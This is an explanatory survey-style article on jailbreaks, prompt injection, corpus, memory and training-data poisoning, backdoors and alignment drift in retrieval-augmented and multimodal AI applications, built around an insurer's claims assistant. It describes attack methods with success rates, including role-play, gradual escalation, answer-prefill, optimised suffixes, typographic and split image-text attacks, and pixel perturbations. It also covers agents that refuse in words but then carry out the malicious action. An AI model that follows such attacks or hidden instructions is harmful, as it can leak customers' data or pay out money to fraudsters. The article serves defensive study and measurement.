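# Jailbreaks, data poisoning and alignment drift in retrieval-augmented and multimodal AI applications

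## What these applications consist of and where attackers can reach them

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. By itself, it can draw only on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually add other parts when they build applications on such a model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for each question and the model uses them to answer. A multimodal model takes images, sound or video as well as text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a search engine or a payment service, and acts on the results.

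Each addition brings in material that the developer did not write, and safe behaviour can then fail in several ways. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Poisoning means planting false or hostile material in what the application reads or learns from. Alignment drift is a loss, deliberate or accidental, of intended safe behaviour in a system already in use.

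### One claim, from upload to payment

Suppose a travel insurer runs a claims assistant that retrieves policy documents, reads photographs and scanned receipts, remembers customers between conversations and can issue payments. A customer finds her suitcase cracked at baggage claim. She uploads a photograph of it and a scan of the shop receipt, and asks whether her policy covers the damage.

Part of the work happened long before she wrote. The insurer gathered its policy wordings, its help pages and notices from airlines into a corpus, the collection from which the application retrieves. Software cut these documents into passages, and an embedding model turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Her question now goes through the same embedding model. The retriever, which ranks the corpus, typically scores each passage by the cosine of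 the angle between its embedding d and the embedding q of the question:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom removes the effect of their magnitudes. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, for example five. The score doesn't depend on whether a passage is true or who wrote it, so an attacker's passage reaches the model if it scores higher than the fifth-best genuine one.

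An image encoder turns the photograph into a series of vectors, and another component projects these into the space in which the model represents words. The scanned receipt and any words printed on it go through the same steps. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a review of 229 works on multimodal models, attributes part of these models' extra exposure to attack to the step that fits different kinds of input into one space.

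The application then joins everything into one sequence, the context:

context = s ‖ m ‖ d₁ ‖ … ‖ dₖ ‖ v ‖ u

The sign ‖ means "followed by". The system instructions (s) set out the insurer's task and rules for the assistant. The other parts are notes from memory (m), the retrieved passages (d₁ to dₖ), the image vectors (v) and the customer's message (u). The order of the parts varies between applications.

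From this context the model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and carries out. Here the first call looks up the customer's policy. The software appends the record to the context, the model runs again, and the next call issues the payment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that tool results usually return to the context without any indication of how far to trust them, and that a call's effects may be irreversible. At the end the assistant writes a note about the claim to its long-term memory, and the note returns as part of m when the customer next gets in touch.

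Outsiders can reach this path at several points. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on the corpus before retrieval, on the ranking, and on the model through the text it receives, as well as attacks that extract private material from the corpus. It reviews 64 attack papers, 42 of which start with the corpus, but only 4 of its 56 defence papers do. The corpus is also the part of the insurer's application with the most authors, because airlines and hotels supply text to it along with the insurer's own staff.

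### Refusal, and the mark that is missing

A model trained only to continue text will also continue harmful text, so developers add safety training to make it refuse harmful requests and follow their rules. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely.

A model that is very likely to refuse a harmful request can still answer it if asked repeatedly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests, plainly worded, to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open model. It gave no harmful answers when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, a second model judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. That figure is rough because they did not check the second model's judgments against human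 labels.

Safety training also covers only what the developer foresaw. Chu adds that it relies on single exchanges, whereas an agent works through many steps. The insurer's own rules, such as making no payment without a matching booking, exist only as sentences in s. This assistant routinely issues payments, so general training against harmful requests gives the model little reason to refuse one.

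Much then depends on whether the model can distinguish the insurer's sentences from everybody else's, and it has no reliable internal mark for doing so. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a conventional model gives a token the same embedding wherever it occurs, so the model must infer from context whether words are an instruction to follow or data to process. Database programmers solved a similar problem with queries that keep commands and data apart, so that the database never executes the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that no equivalent remedy exists for language models because they only ever predict the next token. Developers put delimiters and role labels around untrusted text, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey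 of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the boundary cannot be perfect. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that someone has to guess from the model's internal representation which of the two a given piece is. The lowest error rate that any method can reach is

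error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution. At 0 the guess is a coin toss. At the model's entrance some overlap is certain, since words like "you" and "should" occur on both sides. Deeper in, a word's representation also reflects its neighbours, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. Their result, a preprint by independent researchers, therefore rules out a guarantee under that assumption and does not measure how often a real model goes wrong. It also leaves out designs in which separate software decides about payments and other permissions.

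Zverev and colleagues mark data more distinctly by rotating the embedding of every data token by a fixed amount, so that the same word enters the model in a different form when it arrives as data. On one test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 28.1% of the time on average, compared with 45.6% for models that had only delimiters and a prompt. The method needs software that knows in advance which text is data.

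### Who attacks, and where the damage sits

Chu ranks the parties to an agent by how much authority their instructions should carry. The developer comes first, followed by the operator (here the insurer), the user, and finally the environment, meaning web pages, documents and tool results. Because of the missing mark, the model can treat text from the environment as if it came from the developer. The ranking also helps distinguish attacks that look alike on the screen.

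| Threat | Who acts | What they write to | When the damage appears | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Their own messages and uploads | In the same reply or conversation | Usually until the conversation ends |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | A page, file or tool result that the application reads | When the model follows the instruction | While the content stays within reach |
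| Corpus poisoning | Anyone who can add to the corpus | Documents, images or records | When a question retrieves the item | Until someone removes the item |
| Memory poisoning | A user or a third party | The agent's long-term memory | Often in a later session | Until someone deletes the note |
| Training-data poisoning | Anyone who can supply training examples | The training data and, through them, the weights | After training, perhaps only on a trigger | Until retraining removes it, if it does |
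| Alignment drift | Possibly nobody | Weights, context or memory | At once or over many sessions | While the changed part stays in use |

In a jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden result, as when a customer talks the assistant into drafting a fake hotel invoice. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that the application reads, and the user may be the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Similarly, the insurer's assistant might read a hotel's web page that contains a hidden sentence about where to send refunds. A customer who hides such a sentence in her own receipt combines the two attacks, because she wants the forbidden result herself but places the instruction in content the application reads. The method probably matters more to the defender, because a filter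 on typed messages would miss her receipt.

An attacker can poison the corpus without planting any instructions. A planted passage can falsely state that the policy covers ski equipment, and the model, working as designed, repeats it. Once the insurer finds and deletes the passage, the false answer loses its source. Training-data poisoning changes the model's weights, so deleting the hostile examples after training does not undo their effect. Those examples may also have installed a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present and that ordinary testing can easily miss.

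Surveys classify these threats differently. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, put training-data poisoning and jailbreaks in one class because in both, data corrupt a model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues exclude prompt-only jailbreaks and count a threat only if outside knowledge carries it, gives it a way in or makes it markedly worse. For someone repairing an application, it is more useful to distinguish threats by where the damage is.

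Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's internal values, such as its weights, while a black-box attack does not. An outsider attacking the insurer will normally see only the assistant's replies. White-box experiments are still relevant to that case, because an attacker can prepare an input on an open model and try it on a closed one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this a transfer attack, and distinguish it from a direct attack, which is prepared on the target itself. An adaptive attack is one the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. A defence that stops old attacks may do much worse against an adaptive one.

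### What "alignment drift" refers to

Researchers use "drift" for several kinds of change, which need not be slow. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses "alignment drift" for a model's loss of refusals or other safe habits when its weights are changed by fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. The loss can be gradual or abrupt, and can happen even if the new data are harmless. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) uses the same phrase for the growing influence of past conversation on present output. As this influence grows, the user may feel that the system suits her better and better. *Agent Drift* (2026) also describes change without retraining, and traces it to context and to memory that several agents share. Chu's survey distinguishes drift by the absence of any planted item; behaviour shifts through accumulated exposure to a biased environment.

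The related term "safety drift" has two more meanings. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) uses it for agents that refuse a malicious request in words but start to carry it out some steps later, because the refusal was only text and did not stop the loop. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses it for a series of actions that are each safe alone but unsafe together. For example, the claims assistant routinely opens customers' passport scans and writes to hotels, but an email sent after it opens a scan may leak the scan. Runs in that paper's experiments typically took between 2 and 25 steps, so this can happen within a single task. It is doubtful whether this second case should be called drift, since the assistant would have taken either step at the outset and no safe behaviour weakens along the way.

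The effect of a change depends on whether it is in the model's weights, context or memory. Altered weights affect every customer from the moment the insurer installs the new model, and a test before launch can reveal the loss. An altered context affects only one conversation. Altered memory also affects the customer's later conversations, or those of all customers if they share a memory store.

### What an attack success rate measures

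Most experiments on these threats report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal as the study defines it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calculates ASR as the share of responses under attack that break the rules, counting only the responses that evaluators assessed. The benchmark compares this with the rate of unsafe responses without an attack, because the attack would otherwise look strong against a model that gives unsafe responses anyway.

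Studies differ first in how they count attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three variants: the average over all attempts, the share of goals for which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and the share for which at least one of several versions of the attack succeeds. The choice can swamp everything else. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

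1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 attempts will succeed about 60% of the time, as Nguyen and colleagues calculate. Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect of repeated attempts in a comparison published by Huang and colleagues (2023). Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, which varies a model's sampling settings, and 31% for GCG, an established attack that appends an optimised string to the request. For their own method, they counted a request as broken if the best of 392 responses passed the test, whereas the GCG figure was based on one response per request. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

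A person or a program must also judge each response. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three open models by several methods. Translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. They read 50 responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

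Even a judge with a fixed accuracy can mislead. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The rate that a study can expect to report is then

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose attackers defeat each of two systems exactly half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system, that system will appear to fail in 60% of cases. If the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, that system will appear to fail in 46%. The judge classifies 80% of the responses from each system correctly, and the 14-point gap comes entirely from its errors.

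The requests used in testing also matter. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a question about succeeding on adult dating apps, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable rule. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that many attacks come in families with adjustable settings, and a published success rate may describe only one configuration.

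Attack success rates are harder still to compare for applications with retrieval and tools, because "success" may mean that the model gave a forbidden answer, that the retriever returned a planted passage, that the customer read a false statement or that money left an account. A 90% rate for one of these outcomes is not comparable to a 90% rate for another. Attackers also get different numbers of tries. A customer can put the same request to the claims assistant a hundred times in an evening, while an attacker who doctors a hotel page has to wait for a claim that leads the assistant to it.

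## Jailbreaks by text

Most text jailbreaks change the wording or setting of a forbidden request so that a model that refuses the plain version answers the altered one. They exploit weaknesses in how developers train a model to refuse.

### Why refusals fail

A developer trains the same weights both to help and to refuse, and these aims can conflict. Kumari, in *Explained*, traces jailbreaks to this conflict. For example, the claims assistant should refuse to draft an invoice for a hotel stay that never took place. If the customer says she needs a sample for a staff training course, she is requesting the same document but has added a reason to help. Refusing and helping are both continuations of the same context, and no separate part of the model checks her request against a list of forbidden things. Enough reasons to help can therefore make the model more likely to comply.

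Safety training also covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands. A model learns ciphers, rare languages and program code from the enormous body of text it first trains on, but the examples of refusal are far fewer and mostly in plain language. Dark Reading's *Researcher Outsmarts, Jailbreaks OpenAI's New o3-mini* recounts a related diagnosis that OpenAI gave in December 2024. OpenAI said its earlier models had to infer the rules from labelled examples and answer at once, with no time to think through a borderline case. It therefore taught its o3 models the text of the rules and trained them to reason before answering. Eran Shimony of the security company CyberArk said most of the classic attacks no longer worked on o3-mini. But less than a week after its public release, he posed as a historian and got it to explain how to attack a Windows security process.

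Finally, refusal depends heavily on the first words of the answer. A model that writes one token at a time gives a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a context x with probability

P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens, because an answer that opens with an apology continues harmlessly. The probabilities of later tokens may hardly change, since the training examples seldom show an answer that begins helpfully and then turns into a refusal. If something other than the model supplies a helpful opening, those later probabilities determine the rest of the answer.

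### The main families of attack

In a role-play jailbreak, the user gives the model a reason to help by casting it as a character without rules or by posing as someone entitled to an exception, such as a researcher or an administrator. In another variant, the user fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies many times, and the model continues the pattern.

In an encoding attack, the user writes the request in a cipher, a rare language or odd spelling that the model can read but that few refusal examples in its safety training resemble. The model must also understand the disguised request well enough to give a useful answer. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu, most of the answers that at first looked like successes were worthless. Vulnerabilities also differ between models. Shimony told Dark Reading that hiding the harmful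 word in ASCII art worked well on Meta's Llama models but failed on OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Gradual escalation spreads a harmful request over a conversation. The user starts with innocent questions and moves a little further each time, so that no message looks much worse than the one before. The model's earlier answers also become part of the context it continues. Microsoft described this technique in 2024 as Crescendo and said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* (2025) reports that the security company Tenable jailbroke GPT-5 with a similar approach within 24 hours of its release in August 2025. The jailbreak took four messages, although OpenAI and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours trying to break the model beforehand.

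An attacker can also write the start of the model's answer. Some programming interfaces let the caller supply the opening words and have the model continue from there, which is useful for fixing an answer's format. FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI systems, tried this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they supplied the same short opening each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The 99.4% is a maximum, but we would expect a gap this large if the model's refusals depended almost entirely on its first words.

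The insurer's customers can't do this as long as the insurer's software assembles the context. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, notes that OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service reject requests that contain a ready-made opening. Common server programs for running a model on one's own machines accept them by default, so an insurer that hosts its own model has to block such requests itself.

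Automated search replaces the attacker's ingenuity with computation. With access to the weights, a program can look for a string z that, added to the request x, makes a chosen helpful opening y₁ … yₘ as likely as possible:

maximise over z: P(y₁ … yₘ | x ‖ z)

GCG, the attack in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, works this way, and the string it finds often looks like gibberish. An attacker without the weights can use a second model to propose rewordings and a judge to score the replies, and the program can keep and vary the best ones. The search may also simply combine known tricks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions research by one of its authors that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so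 an attacker can search once and reuse the result.

### How models fared in 2026

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, tested 39 models with and without jailbreaks, and none did as well under attack as in the ordinary safety test. For some models the difference is almost the whole scale. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, put requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese model, through its maker's official interface. It refused every direct request. They then tried three attacks:

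| Attack | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretended developer test mode | The user's message | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented user with special authority | The user's message and the system instructions | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Invented safety check and helpful opening, placed in the answer | The user's message, the system instructions and the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

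The quickest attack also needed the least access. Someone had shared it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model before FAR.AI tried it on the new one, where it worked unchanged. Disguising a request can make a model's answers less capable, but the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Their makers can improve the next version but can't fix the copies people already have.

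Text jailbreaks also worked on closed models, which their makers run on their own servers, when investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested them in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), published that November, covers Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, which the investigators chose because they were the most widely used. The investigators randomly assigned two of the services to a scenario of mass casualties and two to one of economic damage. All four at first refused, removed information or otherwise reacted. The investigators got past these safeguards with well-known techniques, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as role-play, encoding, disguised purposes and gradual escalation. They obtained usable attack-planning information from each service in less than 12 hours. After research, surveillance and interviews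 with experts, GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

GAO's test shows that determined people without special access could get four popular AI products to help plan attacks, but it doesn't give a success rate. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials for statistical significance and provided no basis for ranking the services. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans.

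It is harder to tell how much the chatbots added. GAO concedes that the information was not new, but says the services combined it within hours instead of weeks or months. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether this was any better than an ordinary internet search, and that GAO replied that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. Without that comparison, the figure of weeks or months is only GAO's estimate. The models have also changed since. OpenAI says it reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and generally got more refusals and safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

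Newer measurements come from Gray Swan, a company that tests models and pays people to break them. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are much lower than those for Kimi and DeepSeek, but Gray Swan measured single attempts drawn from a range of attacks, whereas FAR.AI measured how often its chosen attacks worked. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have about an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra at least once.

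The outcomes of jailbreak attempts are probably far from independent. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Each person sent about 1,260 messages on average, enough for almost everyone to succeed at least once if each message had a steady 2.8% chance. Only 1,179 people succeeded at all, with an average of 133 successes each. Many entrants may have given up early, but the uneven results also suggest that skill matters and that people reuse whatever works. The 2.8% is not purely a jailbreak rate, because Gray Swan's contests also collect hidden instructions from third parties.

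### Classifiers around the model

The company that runs a model can add further checks, such as classifiers. A classifier is a separate model, often smaller, that scores how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, and software blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. An input classifier checks the request before the main model processes it, and an output classifier checks the answer as it is generated and can stop it midway. Because a classifier only scores text and does not have to fulfill the user's request, a story that gets the main model to comply may not affect the classifier. An output classifier also helps when an attacker supplies the opening of the answer, because it scores the words that follow.

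Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Developers can therefore extend the classifiers to new languages and disguises by generating more examples. The successor, introduced by Anthropic in 2026, evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer in agreed code words can look innocent by itself. It also runs a light check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more computation. For example, if the first check adds 1% to the main model's computation, the second adds 25%, and 5% of exchanges reach the second, the average added computation is 1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 2.25%, compared with 25% for running the second check on everything.

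False refusals are harder to reduce because honest users vastly outnumber attackers. The claims assistant might receive 100,000 messages a month, 50 of them jailbreak attempts. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other messages would stop about 48 attacks and 500 honest messages, so more than nine in ten of the messages it blocks would be honest. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises that share.

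The best evidence on how well layered safeguards hold comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, which estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four closed models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken, and the costs for the four models differed by more than a hundredfold. Because the test covered whole products, it can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of the models' own refusals. It does show that language models need not be as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek-V4-Pro was.

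A model that withstands one test can still be jailbroken, however. AI Frontiers reports a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks, help with cyberattacks. Classifiers also cover only the subjects their developers chose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers against dangerous cybersecurity uses and published a list of the harms they are and are not designed to prevent. Such a classifier would not be expected to block a customer's attempt to get an undeserved refund.

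### Rating how much a jailbreak matters

With jailbreaks turning up in every leading model, developers need to decide which to repair first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It deals only with safeguards against cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026) explains its four scores, each of which runs from 0 to 3:

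| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert must steer the model throughout | A novice can use it with little effort, and the attack then runs automatically |
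| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the two scores for ease describe how likely someone is to use it. The four scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both the lowest and the highest rating a jailbreak can receive, so a trick that anyone can copy still rates low if it gives attackers no new capability. An attacker gains little from a request to flood a website with traffic, for instance, because black-market services already sell such attacks.

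What counts as new depends on the date. A similar draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, according to SecurityBrief UK. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before its public disclosure would have greatly helped an attacker, but ordinary scanners now find it too.

The moving baseline keeps developers from spending time on harmless jailbreaks, and it reflects the fact that a jailbreak can unlock only what the model can do. Moonshot, for example, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports the company's own, unverified result. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a comparable version without this filtering scored 90.5%. However, each capable open model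 with weak safeguards raises the baseline, so the same jailbreak of a closed model would earn a lower score even though attackers as a whole had become better equipped.

The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft. It also stresses that a jailbreak that scores 0 can still be harmful, and leaves such cases to company policies and ordinary security ratings.

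### When the jailbroken model can act

The claims assistant would be one of those cases. A fraudster who gets it to forge a hotel invoice gains nothing that a word processor couldn't provide. But the assistant can also open customers' records and send the insurer's money, which no public tool can do. The framework's comparison with other models and tools doesn't account for the value of that access.

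Suppose a customer persuades the assistant, over several messages, that she is a supervisor rehearsing an emergency. A model that only writes text would give her a story, but one with tools may fetch a stranger's passport scan or issue a payment. The surrounding software carries out the tool call whether or not the conversation was a rehearsal. This can harm people who took no part in the conversation, and deleting it doesn't recover the scan or the money. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports a similar concern about Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. The testing company Mindgard claimed that a jailbroken version could let hackers run code on computers connected to it and reach the internet.

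Results from a model tested on its own don't carry over exactly to such an application, partly because some jailbreak prompts fail once retrieved documents are added to the context, while photographs and sound give the customer more ways to attempt a jailbreak. The insurer's written rules give some protection. In August 2025, the security company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5 and scored how well it kept to a business's purposes. SC Media reported scores of 1.7% without any safety instructions and 43% with a basic set. A few sentences of text therefore made a large difference, but SPLX sells AI security, and even the higher score would be poor protection for a payment system.

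An attack success rate that is acceptable for a chatbot can be unacceptable for the claims assistant. Attacks on the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November contest succeeded 0.3% of the time. If the claims assistant were equally resistant and could pay out $2,000 without approval, each attempt would be worth $6 on average to a fraudster, and she could make hundreds of attempts. If the payment software enforced a limit of $50 per customer, she could gain at most $50, whatever she got the model to write.

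## Jailbreaks through images and sound

A customer who can send photographs and voice messages to the claims assistant can put a forbidden request in either. The model may understand the request and still fail to refuse it, because developers do most of their safety training on typed text.

### How a picture or recording reaches the model

The claims assistant's image encoder gives the language model a vector for each small patch of a photograph. For recordings, some applications run a speech recogniser first, so the language model receives an ordinary transcript. Others use a model that accepts sound directly, with an audio encoder that turns short stretches of the recording into vectors. This model receives the speaker's tone, accent and background sounds along with the words.

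*Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Das, Jawad and colleagues, 2026) places the basic safeguards of a multimodal system in its language model. The encoders that convert images and sound into vectors do not decide whether to refuse. A photograph of a sentence produces different vectors from the typed sentence, even if the model can read both. Training the model to refuse a typed request may therefore work less well when the request is photographed, just as refusals learned in English may not extend to a rare language.

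Developers often reuse an encoder that was trained on images or sound alone. The whole system then inherits that encoder's sensitivity to small, deliberate changes in the input, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*.

### Requests in pictures

In a typographic jailbreak, the harmful words appear in the picture and the typed message only refers to them. FigStep, an attack from 2023, presents the request as an unfinished list, which models tend to complete. The insurer's customer could photograph a written request for a fake hotel invoice and type a polite message asking the model to follow it. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards, or input classifiers, and found that those that read only text blocked none of the harmful pictures.

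The model itself may still refuse. In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that FigStep succeeded 83.1% of the time on LLaVA-1.6, a small open model, compared with 33.4% for undisguised requests. On GPT-5 it succeeded 5.7% of the time, slightly less often than undisguised requests. Newer versions vary the layout. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that optimises pictures of text with nested layouts on one open model, Qwen2-VL. These pictures also work on closed models.

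An attacker can split a harmful request between an image and a text message so that neither contains the whole request. Suppose a customer uploads a blank hotel invoice and types a name, some dates and a request to fill in the form. The form and the message each look harmless, so separate checks would pass both. The request for a forged invoice appears only when the application combines them in one context. Attackers can also cut the picture into panels that each show a harmless fragment, or scatter the words among unrelated images.

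A picture can also supply misleading context. A photograph of a training room could make the fake invoice look like a classroom exercise, which is a visual version of the role-play jailbreak. Das and colleagues combined misleading context with gradual escalation. They used MM-SafetyBench, a 2023 test set of 13 kinds of forbidden request, in which a generated scene carries the harmful phrase as a caption. Their conversation opened with a harmless question about the scene, moved to a fictional treatment of it and only then turned to the caption. By the third message, the attack had succeeded on 91.5% of requests with LLaVA-1.6-7B, 82.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.3% with GPT-4o.

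On GPT-4o, similar pictures succeeded only 12.3% of the time when sent in a single message, so the conversation seems to matter a great deal. The advantage over the best earlier attack is less certain. That attack shuffles parts of the text and image and reached 68.6% on GPT-4o. Das and colleagues took this figure from its original paper, but in their own tests they counted a response as a success if either of two judge models rated it harmful. A more generous count could explain some of the nine-point difference. The models tested are also old by late-2026 standards.

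### Attackers that vary their methods

Fixed image templates now rarely succeed against some closed models. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested three templates on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, including one that splits the request across panels, and each succeeded about 4% of the time. They then trained an attacker model to write both a description for an image generator and the message that accompanies the image. A second model analyzes the failures and rewrites the attacker's general instructions. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the attacker's weights to make successful combinations more likely.

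The attacker was trained against GPT-4o, but it also succeeded on 78.9% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The attacker had two rounds per request and the templates had one, but the extra round can't explain the gap, because two independent tries with a 4% success rate would succeed only about 8% of the time. A model's resistance to well-known templates is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who changes the template.

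Zhao and colleagues automated the choice of tactics instead. Their method, HACA, has a library of 30 tactics, half for text and half for images. Some alter the layout, some disguise the purpose and some distort characters or pixels. A language model picks six that fit together, other models produce the message and the picture, and the program tries again until it succeeds or has sent ten queries. The test consisted of 350 harmful requests in seven categories:

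| Model | Undisguised request | FigStep | HACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 33.4% | 83.1% | 99.7% |
| InternVL-3.5 (8B) | 16.0% | 31.7% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.6% | 20.0% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 5.7% | 97.7% |
| VLGuard (7B, with safety training on images) | 30.0% | 7.7% | 83.1% |

Repeated attempts raise HACA's success rates, although it needed only 1.9 queries on average against GPT-5. The rates also depend on the judge model, because the search stops as soon as the judge reports a success, even wrongly.

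It is less clear how much the pictures contributed. Zhao and colleagues tested HACA against GPT-5 on 50 requests about illegal activities. With only its text tactics, HACA succeeded 94% of the time. Adding the image tactics raised this to 100%, a difference of three requests. Image tactics alone reached 24%, but that version left the harmful request in the typed message, where GPT-5 could easily recognise it, so the experiment doesn't measure how well pictures work when they contain the request. Still, the results suggest that much of HACA's success against this multimodal model came from ordinary text jailbreaks.

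### Small changes to pixels

An optimised picture needs no visible words. It can look like an ordinary photograph of a suitcase. An attacker with the weights of an open model chooses an answer that the model should refuse to give and searches for a change to the photograph that makes this answer likely:

minimise over δ: −log P(y | X + δ, u)

subject to: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

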